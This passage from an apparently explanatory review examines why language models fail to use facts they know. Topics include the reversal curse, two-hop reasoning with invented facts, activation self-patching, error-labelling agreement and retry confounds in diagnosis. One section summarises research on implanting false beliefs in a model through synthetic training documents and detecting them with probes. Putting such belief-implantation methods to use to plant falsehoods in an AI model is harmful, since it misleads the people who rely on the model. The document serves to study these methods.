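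A model can follow the algorithm almost perfectly and still fail, because errors add up over many moves. If each move has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the model solves the ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time. To solve it half the time, the model needs an accuracy of more than 99.93% per move. Failure on the whole puzzle is therefore poor evidence that a model can't follow the algorithm. However, a sudden collapse at the same point with and without the algorithm does suggest that finding the algorithm wasn't the difficulty.

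Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that models were running into limits on the length of their answers. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models wrote it correctly. The length limit is a serious objection for the largest puzzles, since 15 disks take 32,767 moves, but it is less convincing for eight disks, which take only 255. The program also doesn't show that models can execute the algorithm, because a computer would run it. A model that can write the algorithm but can't carry out the steps itself has the gap that Shojaee and colleagues describe.

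In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) had models solve the puzzle a few moves at a time to get around the length limit. The models still had trouble at around eight disks, so answer length was only part of the problem.

Sinha and colleagues' dictionary test supplies both the facts and the plan. When they inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models without thinking, including larger ones, made more mistakes on later turns. Thinking largely removed this effect. It also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single turn, to more than 1,000 for GPT-5.

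### Are explaining and executing separate capacities?

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zheng Zhang (2025) argues that such failures come from the architecture of language models. On this view, models learn to state a principle and to apply it through "geometrically and functionally dissociated" pathways, which neither better prompts nor more knowledge can reliably connect. Zhang calls this a "computational split-brain syndrome".

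Qwen3-32B's addition fits this description well, since its recorded steps and its answers were largely unrelated. The step-back errors and the Tower of Hanoi results also fit. But the geometric part of the argument is weak, because an explanation of multiplication and a worked multiplication are different kinds of text, and a model would probably represent them differently even if it used the same knowledge for both.

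A limit built into the architecture should also persist in newer models with the same general design, but these models can carry out far more steps, especially with thinking. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves. They gave the strategy to many separate copies of a small model, had each copy make one move, and settled each move by a vote. If the model's ability to execute a rule were disconnected from its understanding of the instructions, it couldn't have made the individual moves so reliably.

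A defender of the architectural claim could reply that the voting and the division into single moves came from outside the model. That is a fair point about unaided models, but it supports only the narrower claim that a model without room to write out its steps can do a limited amount of work before it answers, and that small errors add up over a long procedure. The two-hop results support the first part of this claim, and the dictionary test supports the second. Neither part requires separate capacities for explaining and executing. A person who can explain long division may also make a mistake in a sum with 35 digits, especially without paper.

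## What does teaching a model the fact first reveal?

An experimenter controls how a model receives a fact supplied in the prompt, but not how it learned facts in training. Only the developer could find out how often the training text gave the boiling point of water in La Paz, or whether it included a recipe for boiling eggs there. If it included such a recipe, the model could give the right cooking time without using the boiling point.

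Researchers can get around this by inventing a fact and training it into the model. Suppose a model learns that water boils at 80 °C in the made-up town of Brennick, and then has to adapt the egg recipe for a cook there. The researchers know how the fact was worded in the training text and how often it appeared. No web page gives the cooking time, so the model can't have memorised it.

### Facts learned in one direction

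In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the name first, such as one introducing Daphne Barrington as the director of a film, and others put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. The researchers then tested whether the model could give the description when prompted with the name, and the name when prompted with the description.

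| Order in training | Accuracy in the same direction | Accuracy in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse direction, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data, so drawing more samples would not have singled it out. Larger models, a bigger dataset and extra examples of facts in both orders didn't help. But a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a sentence of this kind when it is in the prompt, so the problem is with facts learned in training.

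This could be either a recall failure or a missing fact. Training may have stored only a link from the name to the description, and not the reverse. Models often recognise the answers to reversed questions about Wikipedia facts when given a list of options, but the list lets them start from each option and check it in the familiar direction. Choosing correctly therefore doesn't prove that they stored the link both ways.

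GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given a parent it had named, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they don't know what GPT-4's training text contained.

The training method also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which was trained to predict the next word. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and report far better results on reversed questions.

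### Biographies of invented people

In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. As Part 3.1 explains, they drew these details independently at random, except for the employer's city, so a model couldn't guess one from another. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had read the second group's biographies but had seen no questions about those people.

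Even direct recall depended on how the biographies presented the facts. With one biography per person, accuracy on direct questions averaged 9.7%. With five differently worded biographies per person, and with the sentences shuffled, it rose above 96.6%. When the researchers instead mixed questions into the original training, accuracy exceeded 85% with a single biography per person.

Models that could recall a fact could not always use it. One model gave everyone's birth month with 100% accuracy but couldn't say whether a person's birth month was even, despite training on 25,000 questions. It succeeded when it first wrote the month, such as "October", and then judged whether it was even. The models also struggled to compare two people's attributes, such as whose university ranked higher. When the attribute had 100 possible values, they did barely better than guessing, even after 2.5 million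 training examples. Some models that could give a full birth date had trouble giving only the year.

These look like failures of recall in context, because the model applies the month correctly once it has written it down. Similarly, GPT-4 could determine whether the sum of two numbers in the prompt was even without writing the sum, but had trouble with such questions about a celebrity's date of birth. Adding worked examples to the small models' training did not help them answer without writing out the steps.

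Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the weakness is inherent to language models, and they report that GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed such questions in May 2024. That conclusion may be too strong, because the larger models in the river comparisons tended to answer in line with the lengths they gave when the two lengths were far apart, even when they wrote nothing before answering. But those models may have learned from the web that the Danube is long. A test with invented rivers would rule out that explanation.

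### Two facts learned apart

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans used invented facts to test whether models can combine two things they have learned separately. For example, a model learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. It then had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse.

For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also included the combined question, answered both with and without written reasoning, so that the model could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the combined questions from this second group.

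All four models recalled the separate facts. They did well on the combined questions when they wrote out the intermediate step, but no better than chance when they didn't. The researchers could measure answer probabilities in two of the models, and in both, the correct answer was about as improbable as a random one throughout training.

The paper also tests the idea that a model finds the bridge entity too late to look up the second fact. If storage order were the only obstacle, about half of randomly arranged pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be near 50%. The researchers forced the right order by training Llama 3's lower layers on the first facts and its higher layers on the second. Accuracy remained near chance, so storing the facts in the right order is not enough.

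Llama 3 answered some of the combined questions when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when both appeared in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs. With a shared document, the model may have succeeded through a shortcut, by learning to associate "Russ" directly with "Showing".

A mixture of invented and real facts gives better evidence. For example, Llama 3 learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and it already knew who created Scala. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it correctly answered roughly 20% of the questions that required both facts. By a rough calculation, it failed about two-thirds of the questions for which it knew both. Its correct answers could not have come from a shortcut learned from the web, because the people were invented.

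Balesni, Korbak and Evans suggest that a model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer separately from learning to respond to "Hay" in a question, and that its internal representations for these two roles may not match. This fits the later finding by Zhang and colleagues that a small model could use a second fact only if its training had combined that fact with others. Real facts about Scala have probably appeared in many such combinations, but Hay's birthplace appeared in none.

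### From memorising a fact to using it

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) followed models during fine-tuning to find out when a new fact becomes usable. They call the difference between recalling a fact and using it the *Knowing–Using Gap*. They used real but obscure facts from databases of biomedicine and academic papers. Before training, the models answered at most 6% of the direct questions correctly.

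In one example, a model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is present in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then had to name a drug that targets a protein present in the embryo. The researchers first trained a separate copy of the model for each combined question, using only the facts needed to answer it. They trained for 30 *epochs*, or passes through the training data, and tested the model after each one. The table gives the ranges across four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights.

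| Training method | Epochs until the model recalled the facts | Epochs until it used them reliably | Combined questions correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.8–10.9 | 15.0–16.9 | 30–33% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.1–2.6 | 4.4–7.9 | 30–61% |

The third column covers only the runs in which the model eventually used the facts. In many runs, it never did. Dai and colleagues suggest that training stalls because it rewards only recall. Once the model answers the direct questions correctly, there is almost no error left to change it further.

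These runs probably overstate how often the models combined facts. Each copy had just learned two answers, only one of which was a drug, so a model that answered any question about drugs with "mecasermin" would have been right. The delay could partly reflect how long this response took to spread to new questions. When the researchers taught the models 1,000 biomedical facts at once, the models recalled about 99% of them but correctly answered only 8% to 18% of the combined questions. For the academic facts, they correctly answered 5% to 8% of the combined questions. This is the closest thing to a recent replication of the two-hop failure with invented facts, but the models date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters.

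In a second task, models had to name something that two items had in common, such as a protein that carries two different drugs. Accuracy was much higher, at 77% to 98%. But the facts about the two items had the same answer, so a model could succeed by recalling either one.

### Moving activations between layers

To find out why the models failed, Dai and colleagues used a form of activation patching called *self-patching*. It resembles the back-patching that Biran and colleagues used on two-hop questions, but it moves activations in both directions and tracks the effect during training. For the question about the embryo, it works as follows:

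1. Run the fine-tuned model on the combined question and save its activations at the word "embryo" after every layer.
2. Run the same question again, and at one layer replace the activations at "embryo" with those saved from another layer.
3. Let the model continue, and check whether it now answers "mecasermin".
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers to map which moves produce the right answer.

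Moving activations, or patching, rarely helped before a model had memorised the facts. Around the time the model could recall them, some patches began to produce the right answer, although the model still failed without them. In runs that eventually succeeded, more and more patches worked until the model could answer correctly without any. At the point of memorisation, at least one patch fully restored the answer in 73% of the successful Llama runs and 63% of the successful Qwen runs. Without patching, the rates were 12% and 5%.

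The table shows accuracy on the combined questions for three Qwen 2.5 models that had learned 1,000 biomedical facts.

| Model size | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Activations from an unrelated question | Best self-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 billion | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| 7 billion | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

As with back-patching, a question counts as solved if any pair of layers works, which allows 1,296 attempts in the 3-billion-parameter model. The control with unrelated activations used the same layer for both steps, which allowed only 36 attempts, so some of the difference may come from the extra attempts. A comparison between positions is more convincing. In runs that had failed, patching at the first item's name scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.14 at a random position.

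The low scores with written reasoning are also surprising, because a model that recalls 99% of the facts should do well once it writes out the first answer, as the models trained on Russ and Hay did. On the task of finding something in common, asking for reasoning lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 79% to 24%. Fine-tuning on short answers may have damaged the models' ability to reason in writing or to follow the required format, which would make written reasoning a poor baseline here.

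In practice, nobody can search all the pairs for the one that gives the right answer. In the first version of their paper, from July 2026, Dai and colleagues therefore tried two fixed moves for every question, one from an early layer to a middle layer and one from a late layer to a middle layer. They reported that this recovered 58% to 75% of the improvement from the best self-patch.

Their detailed results instead give a recovered share of 70% to 77%. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the combined questions rose from 11.4% to 43.5%, compared with 54.2% for the best patch. The share recovered is therefore (43.5 − 11.4) / (54.2 − 11.4), or 75%. The shares on these questions are nearly identical within each model family, at about 75% for all three Qwen models and 70% for all three Llama models. With a few hundred questions per model, chance alone should have produced more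 variation, so the result needs independent replication.

The paper's revised version replaces this method with a change to training. While a model learns the separate facts, an extra objective pushes its activations at a middle layer to resemble those at a later layer. The model then needs no patching when it answers. This training raised accuracy on the combined questions from 9.6% to 18.7% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 13.2% to 15.7% for a Llama model of the same size. The gains are modest, but they are better evidence than the best self-patch results because they don't depend on a search for the right answer.

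Dai and colleagues show that a model can have enough information to answer correctly and still fail to use it. They also conclude that early and late layers store the facts, while the middle layers that do the reasoning can't access them, but their experiments don't establish where the model stores a fact. Patching moves activations, not the weights that contain the facts. Moving early activations to a middle layer also discards the processing in between, so it may work by removing something that interferes with the answer.

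### Do implanted facts reach their consequences?

Changing one fact should often change others, and researchers call these further changes *ripple effects*. If a model learns that someone has moved from Paris to Rome, it should also change its answer about which country that person lives in. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). Dai and colleagues summarise such tests as showing that models could recall the edited facts but failed to use them to answer questions that took several steps.

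Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested more distant consequences with 24 false facts, such as the claim that cakes usually bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They compared three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B to accept a false fact: prompting it persuasively, altering weights associated with particular facts (mechanistic editing), and fine-tuning it on 40,000 varied documents, including news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true.

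The researchers then gave the model tasks that didn't mention the fact. For the cake example, it had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the true fact or the false one, and the researchers dropped unclear answers.

Prompting and document training both affected these answers, though less for blatantly false facts. Mechanistic editing mostly did not. When another model argued against the false fact, models that had only been prompted often gave it up, while those trained on documents usually defended it. More thinking time did not consistently weaken the trained beliefs either.

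This is much better than the two-hop results would suggest, but the test is less strict. The researchers wrote the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true, including some of the fact's consequences. A training document about bakeries may therefore have mentioned the hotter ovens' effect on safety or maintenance. Correct answers show that the training changed the model's behaviour in related tasks, but not that the model worked out each consequence from the fact alone.

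The researchers had good reason to include consequences, because a fact alone often doesn't determine them. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the Earth's year might be a different length, or something else might keep it the same. A test of ripple effects that accepts only one of these answers could mark a reasonable answer wrong.

The gravity example also produced the opposite of the usual gap. A model trained on documents about the false law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a more general method, in which a single round of fine-tuning teaches a model to treat any fact in a special part of the prompt like something it learned in training. This method comes close to document training on some tests but falls short on others.

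### Does fine-tuning store facts differently?

One objection to these experiments is that a model encounters a real fact in many contexts over a long period, whereas fine-tuning may teach an invented fact in a few passes over similar sentences. If the model stores the two differently, its failures with invented facts would reveal little about how it uses real ones.

Fine-tuning can't be the whole cause of these failures. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned their facts during initial training and still couldn't use or reverse them without help. Golovneva and colleagues say the reversal curse persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites earlier work as evidence that small models trained on synthetic biographies store and use facts in much the same way as large models. Large models also fail many two-hop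 questions about real facts.

Other results support the objection. Llama 3 could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, but not two invented facts it had learned separately. Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true statements they had implanted in the same way. The probe detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. It may have picked up on style, since the artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

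The variety of the training text may matter more than whether the model learns a fact early or late. Five varied biographies made facts far easier to recall than one, and Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents spread a false fact's influence more widely than paraphrases did. Researchers could test this directly by teaching the same invented facts in initial training and in fine-tuning, with equally varied text and the same number of repetitions, and keeping the applied answers out of both.

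Until then, the failure rates from invented facts are best treated as estimates for facts that appear in only a few forms in a model's training data. They may be about right for a company rule that appears in one handbook, but are probably too high for the effect of altitude on boiling water, which appears in physics lessons, cookbooks and climbing guides.

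## How can a single wrong answer be assigned to a cause?

Failure rates describe many answers at once, but a developer who finds one wrong answer, such as eight minutes to boil an egg in La Paz, wants to know what caused it. The developer can read the model's written reasoning, ask the model about each fact the answer depends on, or add information to the prompt until the answer is correct.

### Reading the written reasoning

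Reading the wrong answer takes the fewest resources because the model doesn't have to be run again. A person or another model can do it, and another model did so for KLEAR's error labels. Each question in *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) shows a drawing of a molecule or reaction, describes an observed effect, and offers four explanations based on different parts of the drawing. A chemist sorted three models' wrong answers into perception errors (the model misread the drawing), knowledge gaps (it lacked the necessary chemistry knowledge) and attribution errors (it identified the relevant features and had the knowledge, but picked the wrong feature as the main cause). Of GPT-5.4's 140 errors on 600 questions, 100 were attribution errors, which are a kind of application failure.

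Three chemists then relabelled all 850 wrong answers independently and chose the same type of error 96.5% of the time. Agreement isn't always this good. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for testing agents on problems with checkable answers, two people agreed on 86.8% of decisions about whether an answer contained a given type of error. A model agreed with them 88.0% of the time on average. These percentages look high partly because most types of error are absent from most answers, so two people who nearly always said "absent" would also agree. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

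κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The two people had a kappa of 0.472, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. They covered slightly less than half the distance from there to perfect agreement. The model's average kappa with them was 0.538.

In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a set of riddles from many cultures, people agreed less on the type of error than on whether an answer was right. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.41 for 13 types of error, and 0.31 without partial credit. People often disagreed, for example, on whether a model had invented something or had named the wrong thing from the right category. A model's agreement with people also depends on the cases used. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a pilot study's 91% agreement came from 23 easy cases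 and did not hold up on a larger sample.

Even perfect agreement would show only that readers understood the text in the same way. The text may not describe what produced the answer, as when models in the river comparisons settled on an answer before producing numbers to support it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the internal concepts a model used when it answered directly with those it used when it reasoned in writing. They then removed the shared concepts and measured how much the answer's probability fell. Similarity between the two sets of concepts did not reliably indicate whether the concepts drove the answer.

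A simpler test, reviewed in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) along with other methods, is to cut off or corrupt the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. But *Why2Speak* (2026) found that this test greatly overstates the role of the reasoning, because disrupting the format alone can change some answers. When it compared partial reasoning with neutral filler, the content of the reasoning had a modest but statistically reliable effect.

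Readers can also mistake a consequence of an error for its cause. Suppose a model writes that La Paz lies at 360 metres, that water therefore boils there at about 99 °C, and that an egg needs eight minutes to boil. The boiling point is the most obvious mistake, but it follows correctly from the wrong elevation. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) addresses this problem by rewriting each suspect step and using the result as evidence of where the error began.

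A good way to check an error's label is to supply the information that was supposedly missing and see whether the model then answers correctly. Chen, Baker and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 descriptions of the drawings and corrected 80% of its perception errors, compared with 20% when they ran the questions again without descriptions. GPT-5.4 had made only ten such errors, but the results were similar for a larger set from another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with 70% corrected by descriptions and 15% by rerunning. Attribution errors largely persisted even with both the descriptions and the relevant chemistry, so the labels were useful here for predicting what would help.

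The labels for the Korean exam questions were less informative. When Kim and colleagues gave two models the required knowledge, this corrected 91.0% and 84.7% of the errors labelled as wrongly recalled facts, but also 75.9% and 78.9% of those labelled as stating the right rule but misjudging when it applied. A label based on written reasoning is therefore best treated as a guess about what to test next.

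### Asking about each fact

A developer can also break the answer into the facts it depends on and ask about each one. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test memory systems for agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks. A memory system stores records of past events and passes some of them to the model when a question arrives. The researchers invented the people and places in the test, so the model has to get the facts from the agent's memory rather than from its own weights. The errors resemble failures to recall facts from the weights, but they have a different mechanism.

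In one example, Vera lives in the invented country of Corvia and has three business trips, two of them abroad. The third, Trip-Grus, was originally to Halewick, in another country, but a later record changes the destination to Corby, in Corvia. When asked how many trips go outside Vera's home country, the system answers three instead of two. No record gives the total, so the system has to find each trip's destination and country, pick out the foreign trips and count them.

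One error spreads through the later steps. The system has the old destination for Trip-Grus, so it puts the trip in the wrong country, adds it to the list of foreign trips, and gets the wrong total. Questions about these four points would get four wrong replies, although the last three could all follow from the first. To find where an error enters, Gao, Wu and colleagues look for wrong replies whose inputs are all correct, which they call the *failure frontier*.

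They then ask the model about each point twice. The model answers first from the records that the memory system fetched for the larger question, and then from the records that the system fetches for the smaller question alone.

| Reply from the records already fetched | Reply after a separate search | Class in *MemDerive* | Closest equivalent for facts in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Ungathered | Failure of recall in context |
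| Wrong about a recorded fact or rule | Still wrong | Unretrievable | Missing fact, or recall failure on a direct question |
| Wrong about a result that the system must work out | Still wrong | Misderived | Application failure |

In the four memory systems, 61% to 85% of wrong answers contained an ungathered fact or result. Many answers had more than one cause. In Mem0, 78% of wrong answers contained an ungathered fact or result, 56% an unretrievable one and 22% a misderived one. These shares add up to 156%, so at least 28% of Mem0's wrong answers contained errors of more than one class.

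Vera's trips are an example of this. The system can't retrieve the new destination of Trip-Grus, even when asked directly. It also fails to gather the fact that Corby is in Corvia, although it can return this fact when asked. Supplying only the second fact doesn't correct the total, because the system still uses Halewick as the trip's destination.

Gao, Wu and colleagues tested their diagnoses by rebuilding the answers from the bottom up. Using Mem0's replies to the separate questions corrected 33% of its wrong answers, and replacing the remaining wrong facts with the right ones raised this to 39%. The other 61% stayed wrong, even though only 22% had contained a wrongly derived result. One reason may be that an error low in the chain hides errors above it. If a step receives a wrong input, its wrong output doesn't show whether the model could have done the step correctly. Rebuilding the answers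 may also have introduced new errors.

Likewise, a model that places La Paz at sea level may also get the boiling point of water and the egg's cooking time wrong. These errors don't show that it lacks three separate pieces of knowledge. To test a later step fairly, the experimenter has to include the correct earlier result in the question, for example by asking for the boiling point of water at 3,600 metres.

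When an answer has several faults, one label isn't enough. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) examined cases in which models made the right decision under a set of rules but justified it incompletely. Of 391 responses that left out a condition, 385 also had another kind of fault. The researchers count a response with two faults as half a case of each. This makes the totals add up, but it doesn't show that the faults mattered equally. A cause, its effect and a harmless side effect can also look the same when the original error is unknown. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by planting an error at a known step in a search and then checking whether a diagnostic method finds it.

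Unless they are lucky guesses, correct answers to separate questions show that the model has the facts, but they don't show that it recalled them while writing the recipe.

### Adding information until the answer is right

The third method changes the original problem instead. In *AuDiR*, Wei and colleagues test a model that accepts audio. Each of the 201 items has a recording, a question with four options, a general rule, and a written description of what a careful listener would need to hear. The model answers in three separate runs, and the first run it gets right determines the label.

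| What the model receives | Label if this is the first right answer |
|---|---|
| Recording and question | Capable |
| The same, plus the rule | Missing knowledge |
| The same, plus the rule and the observations | Failed perception |
| No right answer in any of the three runs | Failed application |

In one type of item, a car drives past a microphone and the model has to estimate its speed. The engine's tone is higher as the car approaches and lower as it moves away, which is the Doppler effect. If the engine produces a tone of frequency *f*₀, the car's speed is *v* and the speed of sound is *c*, about 343 metres per second, then the microphone picks up

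*f*ₐ = *f*₀*c* / (*c* − *v*) as the car approaches, and

*f*ᵣ = *f*₀*c* / (*c* + *v*) as it moves away.

Dividing one equation by the other removes *f*₀, which the listener doesn't know, and leaves

*v* = *c*(*f*ₐ − *f*ᵣ) / (*f*ₐ + *f*ᵣ).

Suppose the two tones are 210 and 180 hertz. The speed is then 343 × 30/390, which is about 26.4 metres per second, or 95 kilometres per hour. In the first run, the model has to hear the tones, recall the equations and do the calculation. In the second, it has the equations. In the third, it also has the two frequencies, so it only has to do the calculation. The correct option comes from the car's cruise control setting, so it doesn't depend on anyone's analysis of the sound.

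Gemini-3.8-flash answered 29.3% of the items correctly when given the recording and question, 31.3% when the rule was added, and 98.5% when the observations were then added. On these results, 59 items count as "capable", 20 as "missing knowledge", 122 as "failed perception" and none as "failed application". The jump to 98.5% is too large to be luck, so the model can evidently solve nearly all these problems when it has both the rule and the observations in writing.

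The labels for individual items are much less reliable. Guessing among four options would give about 50 right answers in the first run, so most of the 59 items labelled "capable" could be lucky guesses. If the model had guessed again on the 142 items it got wrong in that run, it would have got about 35 right, more than the 20 labelled "missing knowledge". The model also got 16 items wrong with the rule that it had answered correctly without it, so the net gain was only four items.

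No items were labelled application failures, partly because of how the labels work. The model got three items wrong even with the rule and the observations, but it had answered each of them correctly in an earlier run, so they kept their earlier labels. The labels also depend on the order in which the information is added. Because the observations never appear without the rule, an item labelled "failed perception" may have needed both. A run with only the observations would help identify such items.

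Wei and colleagues warn that the labels describe responses to added information and "do not establish a unique internal cause". They ran each condition only once and did not measure how stable the labels were. Even when a description of the sound corrects the answer, the model may have already detected the tones but been unable to turn them into numbers.

### The retry problem

A model's answers vary between runs, so adding useless information can appear to fix a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any run. It will fail about 30 of them on the first run. If the experimenter reruns those 30 with nothing added, the model will solve about 21. If the experimenter adds a fact that has no effect, the model will still solve about 21, and the fact will seem to have helped.

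The model appears to improve only because the experimenter retested just the failures. If the experimenter also reran the 70 problems it had solved, about 21 of those would now fail, and the overall score would still be about 70%.

Adding information in stages makes this worse, because each stage gives the model another chance. If neither the rule nor the observations had any effect on these 100 problems, *AuDiR* would still label about 70 as "capable", 21 as "missing knowledge", 6 as "failed perception" and 3 as "failed application". The labels would suggest different causes, even though every problem had the same 70% chance of success at each stage.

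The number of failures a retry corrects depends on how the model's chance of success varies across problems. If *pᵢ* is its chance of solving problem *i*, the expected number of problems it fails once and then solves is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). A model that always solves 70 problems and never solves the other 30 has the same average score as one with a 70% chance on each, but a retry corrects none of the first model's errors. *ChemExplain* found that a plain rerun corrected 15% to 20% of perception errors. It used the majority of three answers, so it had already excluded some failures due to a single unlucky run.

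The first step in the remedy is to run each problem five times unaided and diagnose only those that fail every time. In the example, a problem with a 70% success rate has only a 0.24% chance of failing all five runs, so it will almost never be included. Because this rule leaves out intermittent failures, the experimenter should report how many there were.

The experimenter then needs to rerun the failed problems with the fact added and, as a control, with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Suppose the model now solves 27 of the 30 with the fact and 21 with the irrelevant sentence. The fact accounts for only about 6 of the 27 successes. For a single problem, nine right answers in ten runs with the fact and two in ten with the irrelevant sentence would be good evidence that the fact helped. If the irrelevant sentence produced seven right answers, the evidence would be weak, because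 a difference that small often arises by chance.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) used a similar design with small models that write programs. After a program failed, the model tried again with nothing added, with the failed program and a notice that it was wrong, or with the failed program and its test results. The second condition measures the effect of rereading a failed attempt without useful feedback. According to the paper's subtitle, blind retries outperformed attempts at repair.

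If the model always chooses the most likely next piece of text, as in Wei and colleagues' work, rerunning the same prompt will usually give the same answer. But any added sentence changes the prompt and may change the answer if two answers were almost equally likely. The irrelevant sentence is therefore still needed, preferably in several wordings.

### When added information makes the answer worse

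Some of the 16 *AuDiR* items that became wrong with the rule may have changed by chance, since lucky guesses often fail on a second run. Added text can also cause errors. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a set of instructions that they had optimised for a smaller model. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 62.0% to 13.6%, but 74.1% of its responses still contained a correct answer, compared with 76.8% without the instructions. The model had filled the answer field with a worksheet of facts, so the scoring program marked it wrong. An experimenter who looked only at the scores could have mistaken this formatting problem for a failure of reasoning.

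Jin and colleagues took precautions that would also suit tests of recall. They ran each condition three times, changed one thing at a time, and labeled each failure before looking at what corrected it, so the result couldn't influence the label. In 59.7% of their comparisons, none of the single changes they tried produced a correct answer.

When a wrong answer has two causes, correcting only one may have no visible effect. If a model lacks the boiling point and also doesn't know that an egg cooks more slowly in cooler water, supplying either fact alone may leave the recipe at eight minutes. An experimenter who adds the facts one after the other will attribute the whole correction to the second. The experimenter therefore has to test each fact alone and then both together. Some cases will remain unclear even then. *CARE* (2026), which describes a way to improve customer-service agents, uses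 the label "multi-cause or unknown" for failures that can't be traced to one factor by replaying them.

### A decision table for the egg recipe

Suppose the experimenter gives the model each version of the La Paz problem ten times, in separate conversations. In the table, "right" means at least eight correct answers out of ten and "wrong" means at most two. If the result falls in between, the experimenter does more runs. A recipe is correct if it lengthens the eight minutes by a reasonable amount. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the model also leaves the recipe unchanged for a town on the coast. This check guards against over-application, as do the everyday scenarios with the constraint removed.

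"However asked" includes having the model complete a page from a mountaineering handbook as well as answer a direct question. A diagnosis of "missing fact" is still always provisional.

| Boiling point asked separately | Recipe with an irrelevant sentence | Recipe with the boiling point supplied | Further result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, however asked | Wrong | Right | None needed | Missing fact |
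| Wrong when asked directly, right when completing the handbook page | Wrong | Right | None needed | Recall failure |
| Right | Wrong | Right | None needed | Recall failure, in context |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The model also lengthens the time for the coastal town | Undecided: it may react to any mention of a boiling point |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The reply uses 88 °C, and the model knows that eggs cook more slowly in cooler water | Application failure |
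| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The reply never uses 88 °C | Undecided: the model may have disregarded the sentence |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model doesn't know the effect of cooler water, however asked, and adding that fact corrects the recipe | Missing fact: the effect of cooler water |
| Wrong, however asked | Wrong | Wrong | The model can state the effect of cooler water, but the recipe is right only when the prompt supplies both facts | Two causes: a missing fact and a recall failure |
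| Wrong, however asked | Wrong | Wrong | The recipe is still wrong with both facts supplied, although the reply uses them | Two causes: a missing fact and an application failure |
| Right or wrong | Right | Right | The recipe was wrong on the first attempt | Undecided: the first error may have been bad luck, or any added sentence may help |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The recipe is also right with nothing added | Undecided: the supplied fact does harm, so check its wording and the format of the answers |
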